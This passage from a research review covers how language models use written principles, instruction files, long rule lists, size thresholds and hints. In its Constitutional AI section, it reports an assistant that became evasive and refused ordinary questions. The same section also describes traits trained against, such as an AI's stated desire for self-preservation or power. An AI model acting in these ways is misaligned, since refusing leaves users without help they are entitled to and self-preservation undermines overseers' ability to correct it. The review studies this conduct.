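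It is less clear that the principles help at all. In the main BBH results, which cover 14 tasks and three models, at least one kind of principle beat the baseline in 37 of 42 combinations. But Zhang and colleagues chose these tasks because they showed the most meaningful differences. On the 13 tasks in the appendix, at least one kind beat the baseline in only 10 of 39 combinations, although the baseline was already perfect in six of the others. Testing two kinds of principle also gives the method two chances to beat the baseline by luck.

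The appendix also counts repaired and broken answers for all 27 tasks. The paper does not name the model behind these counts, but the numbers are close to those for GPT-3.5 with low-level principles. In total, 303 wrong answers became right and 345 right answers became wrong. The principles repaired 31 answers and broke 10 in a task about ordering events in time, but repaired 14 and broke 38 in one about humorous misspellings of names.

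Some of the small gains are probably noise. For a task on evaluating logical expressions such as "not not (False and not False)", GPT-4's high-level principles included advice to be concise and avoid redundancy, which has nothing to do with logic. Accuracy still rose from 96.8% to 97.6%, or two more right answers out of 250. A low-level principle from the same task, that a double negation cancels out, does address a mistake a model could make.

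Good principles help only if the model can apply them. When Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-2-70B, an open model, principles written by GPT-4, it did slightly worse on both mathematics tests than without them. Without the solved examples, GPT-4 still gained about three points on HotpotQA from either set of principles, but Gemini Pro fell from 19.75% to about 3%.

### One broad principle or many specific ones

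*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tests how well a very broad rule works, using a principle that amounts to "do what's best for humanity". In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, the principles help to change the parameters of the final model, so this is not a correction in the sense used here. However, the principles are also put in the prompt of another model, which has to apply them to cases that their writers did not foresee.

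This feedback model reads a question, two responses and a principle, and chooses the better response. A preference model learns from thousands of these choices to give any response a score. In the specific version, Kundu and colleagues wrote four principles for each of five unwanted traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. In the general version, they used nine wordings of the idea that a response should be good for humanity. They trained one pair of preference models on the same questions and responses, so only the principles differed.

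Kundu and colleagues tested the preference models on nine sets of questions about related traits, each with a harmless answer and at least one risky one. The general principle worked nearly as well as the specific ones for some traits and somewhat worse on average. It worked worst on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity, where the model using it favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. A model given only the broad principle has to infer the connection between an AI's identity and the good of humanity, which is not obvious.

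The ranking was reversed on ordinary harmfulness, such as toxic or illegal advice. The models trained with the general principle identified harmful responses better than the model trained with the specific principles. This would be expected if the principles differ mainly in breadth, since the specific ones covered five traits and did not mention toxic language, while a response can be bad for humanity in almost any way. On the nine sets about traits, the general principle seemed to work only for the largest preference model tested, which had 175 billion parameters.

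A broad principle can also lead a model to avoid risk by not answering questions. When Kundu and colleagues used the general preference model as the only source of reward in reinforcement learning, the assistant became evasive after about 250 steps. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it typically replied that it was not designed to give advice on such matters. Adding human judgements of helpfulness largely solved the problem, and people then rated the assistant nearly as harmless as one trained with specific principles about harm.

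Kundu and colleagues think leaving the meaning of "good for humanity" to the model could be a huge problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, raises the same concern, arguing that the model fills in the meaning from its training data and that any resulting bias may be hard to notice before people use the system. A specific rule spells out more of the meaning in advance, so others can read it and object.

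### Mistakes without explanations

The methods described so far assume that someone should put the lesson into words. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *No Need for Explanations*, found that models often do better without the words. They put eight mathematics questions in the prompt in one of three forms:

- Each question has a right answer.
- Each question has a wrong answer and a right answer.
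- Each question has a wrong answer, an explanation of the mistake and a right answer.

Older models supplied the wrong answers, and GPT-4 wrote the explanations, which the researchers checked. On four sets of mathematics problems, seven models then solved new questions, edited wrong answers, and judged whether answers or individual steps were correct.

Prompts that showed wrong and right answers without explanations beat prompts that added explanations in 88% of the combinations of model, problem set and task, and beat prompts that showed only right answers in 85%. On average, they outscored the prompts with explanations by 1.9 points for solving new questions, 2.2 for editing and 6.2 for judging whole answers. The differences were modest but appeared in models from several companies.

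A prompt with wrong answers is longer than one with only right answers, and the extra length alone may help. Alazraki and colleagues therefore added six more solved questions to the prompt with right answers, which made the two prompts about the same length and also gave the model a wider range of examples. The prompt with wrong answers still had a higher average score on every problem set, except for a tie in judging answers on one. In a second control, with one of the models, they showed two different right answers to each question instead of a wrong and a right one. Including wrong answers again led to higher scores, by 1.5 points for judging and 4.4 for editing and solving.

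Neither control accounts for the length of the explanations, which made the third prompt the longest. Irrelevant explanations of the same length would have shown whether the problem was length or content.

Alazraki and colleagues think that the models imitate the explanations they are shown too closely. When asked to explain mistakes themselves, models that were shown explanations reused more word pairs from them and wrote 373 characters on average, compared with 237 for models that were shown only wrong and right answers. Human raters found the two groups' explanations about equally good, with average scores of 1.01 and 0.98 out of 2, while those from models that were shown only right answers scored 0.68. The models could apparently work out what was wrong with an answer by comparing it with the right one.

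This is evidence against long explanations of individual mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about general rules, because each explanation covered one worked problem and the experiment did not include a short rule covering all eight. Wang and Li's results fit this distinction. Guidelines without the assistant's analysis had helped, but when they added the analysis to the past mistakes and guidelines, Flan-T5's score on BBQ fell from 85.3% to 80.0%. They too noticed the model imitating the analysis instead of answering.

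### Instruction files for coding agents

The most common stored rules today are probably those for coding agents, systems in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands until a programming task is done. Many software projects contain a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session. Developers can add a line to this file when the agent does something they do not want repeated. The files usually also contain project descriptions and instructions that did not come from any mistake.

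Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They collected 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. The developers' files averaged 641 words. Four agents attempted each task with the developers' file, again with a file written by a language model, and again with no file. The agents also attempted 300 tasks from older, well-known projects, which had no developers' files. A task counted as solved if the agent's solution passed automatic tests.

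The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Files written by a model lowered it by 2% on the new tasks and 0.5% on the old ones, which could also be chance. The model-written files raised the cost of a task by more than 20%, because the agents took more steps. Stronger models did not reliably write better files, and a file's length made no significant difference.

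The rules in the files changed what the agents did. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for installing Python software, the agents used uv 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when the file did not mention it. They also ran more tests and read more files, but they did not solve many more tasks. The rules may still be useful, since a project may want its own tools used for reasons that the tests do not measure.

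*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports 288 runs on 17 tasks with two newer agents, Claude Code and Codex. The agents worked with no context file, with the file always in the prompt, or with notes they could consult when needed. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of runs respectively, and Codex in 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. With so few tasks, the experiment would have missed even a difference of 30 percentage points almost half the time, so the lack of an effect is weak evidence on its own.

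The failures that came close to success are more informative. In one, an agent asked to improve a program that translates code wrote the whole improvement but introduced a bug. In another, the agent had to renew a login before it expired, but its code renewed the login only after a failure. Khatri argues that the agents in these cases lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project, so nothing in the file would have helped. The same limit appeared with single answers, where some models failed even after a user told them the fix.

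One rule does seem to have worked. The file for one project warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with the file in the prompt, and the average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This comes from only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the experiment. But such a rule should help, because the agent could not have known how slow the tests were without running them, and it could easily act on the information.

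Agents can also write their own lessons. In Reflexion, an early method, an agent writes a comment on its failure, which then goes into the prompt for its next attempt. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that later methods of learning from earlier tasks, such as *Dynamic Cheatsheet* and *Agentic Context Engineering* (both 2025), might produce better instruction files, but did not test this. Methods that rewrite the whole prompt can require many model calls. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OPRO, which has a model repeatedly improve a prompt using a set of training questions, needs between 1,500 and 27,000 calls for one mathematics test, compared with about 34 for LEAP.

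### What happens as rules accumulate

A file that gains a rule after every mistake eventually contains many rules. If a model follows each of n rules independently with probability q, it follows all of them with probability qⁿ. At q = 0.95, this probability is about 60% for ten rules but less than 2% for 80.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found a similar decline in practice. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote texts that had to follow 10 to 160 rules at once, such as using certain words or writing a fixed number of paragraphs. By 80 rules, almost no response followed all of them, whether the rules were written as a list, a table or running text. As the calculation shows, this can happen even if a model follows nearly every rule.

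The share of rules followed is more informative. In IFScale, a 2025 test, models write a business report that must include up to 500 given words. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-scored 5,993 of these reports from 24 models and settings. With 500 instructions, the weakest followed 6.7% of them and the strongest 68.9%, or about 34 and 345 instructions. According to *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a survey of such tests, the models' errors were mostly omissions. With 150 to 200 instructions, the models were also noticeably more likely to break those near the end of the list.

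Kutomanov also measured how many rules one model can apply, using rules that replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could apply about 37 rules with 95% accuracy, but only about 18 when every word in the text needed replacing.

Measured success also depends on how responses are checked. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) used programs to check up to ten instructions at once. Kutomanov reports that, with ten instructions, the programs found 21.3% of responses fully correct, while a language model judge accepted 65.7%. Studies that rely on such judges may therefore greatly overestimate how well models follow long lists of instructions.

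The rules in these tests are simpler than most lessons from mistakes, because they apply to every response. A rule such as "if the question mentions a mistaken date, check which date it asks about" also requires the model to notice when the condition holds. Instructions from real agent applications contain many such conditions, along with other requirements. In AgentIF, a 2025 test built from these instructions, the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the instructions.

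Rules also lose some of their effect during long conversations. One study in Kutomanov's survey followed three models through 20 turns while up to six formatting rules accumulated. The average share of rules they followed fell from 81% to 64%. Repeating all the rules at the end of the prompt raised that share by 22.3 percentage points, so the difficulty was largely in finding rules scattered through the conversation.

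## The size at which models begin to follow corrections

Several experiments between 2021 and 2024 suggested that a language model must reach a certain size before written corrections help it. Researchers put that size at 175 billion parameters, then at 22 billion, then at 3.8 billion. These figures come from different tasks, models and scoring methods, and none of them holds for language models in general. A real minimum would mean that anyone with a smaller model had to retrain it instead of writing a rule.

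### A long prompt that confused small models

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried to make pretrained models behave like helpful and honest assistants by changing only the prompt. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant always gives polite, helpful and accurate answers. They tested models from Anthropic with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

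One test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, designed so that larger models would do worse. In the first version of the paper, the prompt seemed to help larger models and hurt smaller ones. Askell and colleagues had mistakenly used a non-standard form of the test, and the corrected version shows only a slight gain for the largest models. These models had been trained to answer as if the prompt were there, which changed their parameters, so even this gain is not strictly the effect of a correction.

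The results for programming are clearer. With the prompt, smaller models did significantly worse at writing Python functions, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. Askell and colleagues presume that the prompt confused the smaller models. That seems likely, since it put 4,600 words of conversation about other subjects before a short programming task. So the result may be weak evidence of how small models respond to a one-sentence correction.

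### Removing named words from a sentence

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues used a much simpler task. They gave models a sentence with up to ten offensive words and told them to remove up to three particular words. An answer counted as right only if it exactly matched the target sentence. They tested four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and of InstructGPT, a version with extra training to follow instructions. OpenAI had not published the sizes, so those given for the three smaller models are outside estimates.

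| Model size | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| About 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| About 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| About 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

Scheurer and colleagues concluded that only the largest models could use feedback accurately, and left the others out of their main experiment, in which the largest InstructGPT model used a person's comments to revise its summaries of Reddit posts. The revisions they selected incorporated at least one point from the comments 72% of the time, compared with 15% for revisions written without the comments. Smaller models might also have followed some comments, since a summary can do so without matching a target word for word.

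Small models are now much better at following instructions about particular words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested two models in Italian on Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using five related words. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters, obeyed the rules in 91.2% of 194 descriptions. When the prompt did not mention the forbidden words, only 34.0% of its descriptions avoided them.

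The other model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, is about five times as large. It obeyed the rules 97.4% of the time when it reasoned before answering, but only 72.2% when it did not, well below the smaller model's rate. The tasks differ, because a Taboo player can choose any other words, while Scheurer and colleagues' models had to reproduce the rest of the sentence exactly. Still, the results suggest that a model can follow a simple instruction about words with far fewer than 175 billion parameters.

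### Instructions not to rely on stereotypes

A rule against stereotypes is harder to follow than a list of words, because the model has to recognise what counts as a stereotype. Early results conflicted. One study found that written ethical advice did not make RoBERTa-large, a 345-million-parameter model, less biased. Another found that models could recognise bias in their own text, and that larger models did so more accurately.

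Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested whether the difference was one of size. They used eight Anthropic models with 810 million, 1.6, 3.5, 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters. All had received reinforcement learning based on the same set of human judgements. Each model answered questions under three conditions:

- The prompt contains only the question.
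- The prompt also asks for an answer that is "unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes".
- The prompt contains the same instruction, and the model first writes about how to avoid stereotyping.

Many of the questions came from BBQ, the test of social bias that Wang and Li also used. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi, and the model must say who is uncomfortable using the phone. The question does not give enough information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model's bias score is 1 if all its answers fit the stereotype, −1 if they all contradict it and 0 if it shows no bias.

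At 175 billion parameters, the instruction reduced the bias score by about 43%, and the instruction with reasoning reduced it by about 84%. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that models become able to correct bias on instruction at 22 billion parameters.

The BBQ results are weak evidence for that threshold because the smaller models had almost no bias to correct, so following an instruction could hardly have lowered their scores. Without an instruction, the bias score stayed at or near zero until 22 billion parameters, then rose to a maximum of about 0.20.

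A second test, Winogender, avoids this problem. The model fills in a missing pronoun in a sentence about a worker, such as a nurse whose shift is about to end. Ganguli and colleagues measured how closely the probability of a female pronoun followed the share of women in each occupation. Without an instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every size, so all eight models had something to correct. The instruction alone reduced the correlation only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. When reasoning was added to the instruction, the largest model brought the correlation close to zero, mostly by using neutral pronouns.

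When the prompt instead included the real percentages and an instruction to match them, the correlation for the largest model rose to nearly 1. This makes it more likely that the model was responding to the content of the instruction, and not just becoming more cautious when gender was mentioned.

The third test shows that a model can change its answers in response to an instruction and still not follow it. A law professor describes a student and asks whether to admit them to a class, and only the student's race changes between versions. Without an instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend admitting a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. When it was told to ignore race and reasoned before answering, it was 7 points more likely to recommend the Black student. Ganguli and colleagues note that some people may want such a preference to make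 up for past injustice, but the instruction was to make recommendations "in no way based on the race" of the student.

The amount of training mattered as well as size. With the instruction but no reasoning, the 175-billion-parameter model favoured white students by 15 points after 50 steps of reinforcement learning, treated the two groups equally after about 600, and favoured Black students by 10 points after 1,000. The wording was the same throughout.

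### How the threshold fell to 3.8 billion

In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) repeated the stereotyping tests with seven smaller or newer models, from 355 million to 70 billion parameters. For Winogender, they also varied how specific the instruction was.

| Specificity | What the instruction asks for | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An answer that is not biased and does not involve gender stereotyping | The general rule |
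| 2 | An answer that avoids gender stereotypes about a given occupation | Which part of the sentence to be careful about |
| 3 | An answer with the pronoun "they" | The answer itself |

All models with at least 3.8 billion parameters improved even with the least specific instruction. The second instruction helped the smaller models in this group further, but made little difference to the 70-billion-parameter model, which already gave very few biased answers. With the third, all the models in this group scored perfectly. The third instruction is a leak in the sense used for hints, so it tests only whether a model can follow a direct order. Models with fewer than 3.8 billion parameters could not reliably do even that, which suggests that understanding stereotypes was not their main difficulty.

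Liu and colleagues put the threshold at 3.8 billion parameters, but size was not the only thing that changed at that point:

| Model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 355 and 774 million |
| OLMo | 1 billion |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13 and 70 billion |

The two GPT-2 models, from 2019, could not give answers in the required form. Phi-3, a 2024 Microsoft model trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, did better on BBQ than all three Llama-2 models, including one 18 times its size. Between 1 and 3.8 billion parameters, the developer, training data and post-training therefore change along with size, and any of these could have produced the improvement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no open family covered the whole range of sizes with the same training, and they attribute much of the improvement to Phi-3's safety training. Ganguli and colleagues' models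 are better for isolating the effect of size, since they came from one developer and were trained on the same human judgements.

The two studies also scored pronouns differently. Ganguli and colleagues accepted "he" and "she" as long as the model's choices did not follow the occupation, whereas Liu and colleagues counted only forms of "they" as fair. A model that chose "he" or "she" at random would score as unbiased in the 2023 study and completely biased in the 2024 one.

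Liu and colleagues also told the models to give biased answers. The Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters became more biased on every test, so they seem to have followed both this instruction and the one to avoid bias. But Phi-3 gave fairer answers on Winogender when told to be biased, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 did the same on questions about religion and physical appearance. Liu and colleagues attribute this to safety training. If any mention of bias makes these models more careful, their improvement when told to avoid bias is weaker evidence that they understood the instruction.

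### Whether the thresholds are real jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) popularized the idea of such thresholds. An ability is emergent in this sense if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. Removing named words and avoiding stereotypes on request both seemed to fit this definition.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring often creates the sudden jump in performance as models get larger. A model that gets each token right independently with probability p gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability pᴸ. For long answers, pᴸ stays close to zero until p is high and then rises steeply, even if p improves steadily.

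The word-removal test is scored this way. If the target sentence had 20 tokens, GPT-3's scores of 1.0%, 1.1%, 8.7% and 38.5% would correspond to getting 79%, 80%, 89% and 95% of the tokens right. These per-token figures are only illustrative, because Scheurer and colleagues did not publish per-token results, but they show how a fairly gradual improvement could look like an ability that only the largest model has.

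Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument with the same four sizes of GPT-3, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. The share of completely right answers jumped for the largest model. When they instead counted the wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved steadily with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, depended on exact matching or multiple-choice scoring.

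However, partial credit is not necessarily a better measure of whether a model follows a correction. In the word-removal test, a model that copied the sentence unchanged would get most of the words right while ignoring the instruction. A useful score would need to count separately the named words the model removed and the other words it kept.

Askell and colleagues had a similar problem when measuring offensive language. They had models continue 500 offensive openings, 25 times each, and used a program to rate the toxicity of the results. Average toxicity changed smoothly with model size. Two other common measures, the toxicity of the worst of the 25 continuations and the chance that at least one exceeded a fixed level, changed much less regularly. By all three measures, the prompt reduced toxicity more in larger models, so the choice of measure affected the shape of the trend more than its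 direction.

The scoring method does not explain every jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* found three tasks in which the jump remained under measures that give partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, lists others, including a form of arithmetic and translation from French. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in published results, which divides the total change in score by the typical change from one model size to the next. Four models with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

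*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two multiple-choice tests improved suddenly once a model became good enough at predicting text. The probability the model gave to the right option, a continuous measure, also improved suddenly at that point. A small model can predict text as well as a larger one if its training is better or longer. If the ability to follow corrections depends on text prediction in a similar way, this could partly explain why the apparent size threshold fell so quickly.

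Chance also affects where a jump appears. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The researchers then tested the models on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many sizes, some models could add these numbers and others could not, with few in between, and the two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model at each size could see either a sudden jump or a steady improvement.

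Resetting part of Qwen2.5 and retraining it with 80 different seeds produced a similar pattern in language models. On a multiple-choice test, the versions with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups, one of which scored almost zero because it had not learned to answer in the right form. All the versions with 1.5 billion parameters learned the right form. The addition task also had a real minimum size, but it was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

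As of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, held that scoring explains some of the reported jumps but that others also appear in continuous measures.

The Winogender result is probably the best evidence of a threshold for following corrections. It does not depend on exact matching, and models of every size had a bias to correct. But it comes from a single series with one model at each size, so if Anthropic had trained the models again, the change between 13 and 22 billion parameters might have appeared at a different size. Van Adrichem and colleagues, who used many more models and hints of different lengths, found smooth trade-offs between model size and hint length.

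### Instructions that larger models followed less well

Many rules tell a model what not to do, and for a time larger models seemed to be worse at following them. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) asked models for either the correct answer or an incorrect one to questions from nine sets. Larger versions of GPT-3 and of OPT, a series of models from Meta, did better when asked for correct answers and worse when asked for incorrect ones. The average of the two scores stayed at about 50%.

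That average explains much of the result. Suppose each question has two options and a model chooses the same one whichever instruction it receives. If it knows the right answer 60% of the time, it scores 60% on the original instruction and 40% on the reversed one. A larger model that also ignores the instruction but knows the answer 90% of the time scores 90% and 10%. Its lower score on the reversed instruction comes from knowing more of the answers, not from understanding the instruction less well.

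InstructGPT showed the same trend, even though it was trained to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to three 13-year-olds, who scored on average 31.3 percentage points higher than the models did with the best method. Training small models on the reversed instructions made them better at following those instructions but worse at following the original ones.

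*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports on a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and includes a similar test with the word "not". One question asks what a beagle is not a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". Small models guessed more or less at random. In several model series, those trained with more than about 10²² operations did worse than chance because they chose answers like "dog". The paper points out that this could be dangerous if asking a model to avoid a side effect made the side effect more likely.

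Even then, the trend was not universal. One GPT-3 series with additional training got worse and then better as model size increased, and *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) notes that later work found the same pattern in some of the other competition tasks. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) concluded that training to follow instructions mattered much more than size for reasoning with negation.

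Recent models still make this mistake, but in at least one family the larger ones now make it less often. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared answers to pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" For cases where the model answered the ordinary question correctly, they measured how often it gave a different answer to the negated one.

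| Model | Changed its answer |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% |

The averages for Gemma 3 rise with model size, although the middle model did worse than the smallest on one of the six question sets. The two commercial models did no better than the largest Gemma. The models were more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident in it. This is a little like the 2022 pattern, in which models had more trouble avoiding the answer to a question if they could answer it correctly.

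Negated questions are unusual, and a person might also take "What is not the capital of Spain?" for a typing error. Users are more likely to forbid something directly, as in the Taboo experiment, where Gemma 3 4B obeyed 91.2% of the time. The same model changed its answer to only 39.1% of the negated questions, so a low score on them does not mean that it will ignore a clear prohibition.

Moral questions are closer to real use. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) asked models whether they agreed with statements about what people in a dilemma should do. Open-source models agreed 29% of the time that someone should take an action such as robbing a store. When the statement said that the person should not do it, they disagreed 80% of the time, which the study counts as approval. If the models could only agree or disagree, they also disagreed with the first statement 71% of the time. Adding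 "not" would then have made little difference to their answers, and the apparent approval may mostly reflect a tendency to disagree.

Commercial models varied more. In a robbery scenario in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), approval among American commercial models rose from 40% to 98% when the statement contained "not", but Gemini 3 Flash, also American, was the least affected of all the models tested.

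Models that answer negated questions wrongly may still process the negation. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *How Language Models Process Negation*) examined two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and found internal components that handled negation correctly. Other components, in the later layers, relied on simple shortcuts and often overrode them. When the researchers switched off the shortcut components, accuracy improved greatly without any increase in model size.

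## Whether hints help small or large models more

Small models usually gain more percentage points from hints, mainly because they have more wrong answers to fix, but a model that is too weak for the task may gain almost nothing. Larger models usually fix a bigger share of their wrong answers and need shorter hints to reach the same accuracy. Both patterns can appear in the same experiment.

### Three models with the same hints

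In *Pay for Hints, Not Answers*, Dong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave the same hints to three Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wanted to save money by having an expensive model write only the beginning of an answer and a cheap one finish it. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered 776 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and the first part of each answer became the hint. On its own, this larger model solved 98.0% of the problems.

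| Part of the answer shown | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 77.5% | 84.8% |
| First 10% | 44.2% | 81.1% | 87.8% |
| First 30% | 50.9% | 81.7% | 89.2% |
| First 50% | 57.7% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| First 70% | 66.8% | 89.8% | 94.2% |
| First 90% | 76.0% | 94.1% | 95.2% |

The longest hints helped the smallest model most or least, depending on the measure:

| Effect of a 90% hint | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
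|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | 33.2 points | 16.6 points | 10.4 points |
| Normalised gain | 58% | 74% | 68% |
| Share of the gap to the hint-writing model closed | 60% | 81% | 79% |

Dong and colleagues report the last row, which is normalised gain with 98.0% as the best possible score instead of 100%. This is reasonable if a model that finishes another model's answer will rarely do better than the model that started it.

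Which of the two larger models had the higher normalised gain depends on the length of the hint. Dong and colleagues tested nine lengths, from 10% to 90%. The 8B model did better at six of them, and the 3B model at 20%, 80% and 90%. The result at 20% is probably chance, since the 8B model scored lower with that hint than with the 10% hint. With the two longest hints, both models were close to the hint-writing model's score and had little left to gain. Raw gain also has an exception at 10%, where the 1B model gained only 1.4 points, less than either larger model.

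Raw gain is the right measure for deciding where hints will fix the most answers. Normalised gain is better for judging how well a model uses a hint on a problem it would otherwise get wrong. Neither is much use for choosing a model, because that choice depends on accuracy with the hint. Even with 90% of the answer in its prompt, the 1B model did slightly worse than the 3B model without a hint.

A supervisor writing hints may care most about how long they must be. The 8B model passed 89% accuracy with a 30% hint, while the 3B model needed a 70% hint to do the same.

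The hint length needed also varies widely between problems. For the 3B model, Dong and colleagues searched for the shortest sufficient hint for each of 7,473 GSM8K training problems. The model needed no hint for 80.6% of them and a 10% hint for another 6.6%. Only 0.4% required a 90% hint, and 1.3% stayed unsolved even with one. On a harder set of Chinese school problems, the model solved 46.7% without a hint and failed on 8.7% even with a 90% hint. Some of the successes with short hints may be luck, since each hint length gave the model another attempt.

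These hints are less carefully controlled than those in most studies of corrections. Dong and colleagues cut the answers by length alone, so a 90% hint for a short arithmetic problem may already contain the final number. The small differences in the first table may also be unreliable. That table gives the 3B model's score without hints as 77.5%, but the paper's main comparison gives it as 73.0% on the same number of GSM8K problems. The gap is about as large as the effect of a 30% hint.

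### Hints of every length in five model families

Van Adrichem and colleagues studied many more models, with a different goal. They wanted to help developers predict how well a large model will do on a test before paying to train it. Developers usually extrapolate from small models, but small models all score near zero on a hard test, which leaves no trend to extend. Hints make the test easier, which reveals differences between weak models.

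The hint level H runs from 0, for no hint, to 1, for the whole reference solution without its final answer. They made hints from the solutions in two ways:

- Truncation shows the first part of the solution. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30%.
- Masking shows words from the whole solution but replaces a random selection with a marker. At H = 0.3, the model sees 30% of the words, scattered through the text.

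The Delphi series was tested on 256 problems from GSM8K. Its models span twelve levels of training compute and have between 447 million and 25 billion parameters. Twenty-two post-trained models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families were tested on much harder questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers many fields.

For AIME and HLE, a leading model wrote the reference solutions, and a model then rewrote them to stop before the answer. A text search still found the answer in 177 of the 2,360 solutions. In all but six of these, the answer appeared by coincidence, for example as an intermediate value.

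Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level in every family, and larger models were generally more accurate than smaller ones at each level. The rise was steady with masking, but with truncation accuracy changed little until the hint included most of the solution, perhaps because the opening of a solution often mainly sets up the problem.

The size at which Delphi models began to succeed depended on the hint. Without hints, their scores stayed near zero until training compute reached 10²² operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, about a thousandth as many, scored above 7%. This is further evidence against a single size at which models become able to use help.

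Truncation helped the weak Delphi models much less. Below 10²² operations, none scored more than 12%, even with the whole solution in the prompt. Part of the difference may come from leaked answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues removed the final answer line from the GSM8K solutions for both kinds of hint, but they hid other appearances of the answer only for truncation, so masked solutions could still show it in the last calculation.

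### An exchange rate between hints and size

Van Adrichem and colleagues described each family's results for each kind of hint with one formula:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

- C is the base-10 logarithm of model size, measured in parameters or, for Delphi, in training compute. Adding 1 to C means making the model ten times as large.
- H is the hint level.
- β₁ and β₂ set how strongly size and hints affect accuracy, and β₃ shifts the whole curve up or down the size scale.
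- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- L and A are the lowest and highest values the curve can approach.
- F is a floor. It allows accuracy to stay flat among the weakest models before it starts to rise.

Size and hint level enter the formula only through the sum β₁C + β₂H, so any two combinations with the same sum give the same accuracy. Suppose the hint level rises by ΔH and the model becomes smaller, so that C falls by ΔC. Accuracy stays the same if

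β₁ΔC = β₂ΔH, and therefore ΔC = (β₂/β₁)ΔH

Raising the hint level H by one has the same effect as raising C by β₂/β₁. Because C is the base-10 logarithm of model size, a hint of level H has the same effect as multiplying the model's size by 10 to the power (β₂/β₁)H.

With the invented values β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 3, the exchange rate is 1.5. A hint with H = 0.2 then has the same effect as an increase of 0.3 in the logarithm of model size, which is a doubling. Giving the model half the solution is equivalent to making it 5.6 times as large, and giving it the whole solution is equivalent to making it about 32 times as large.

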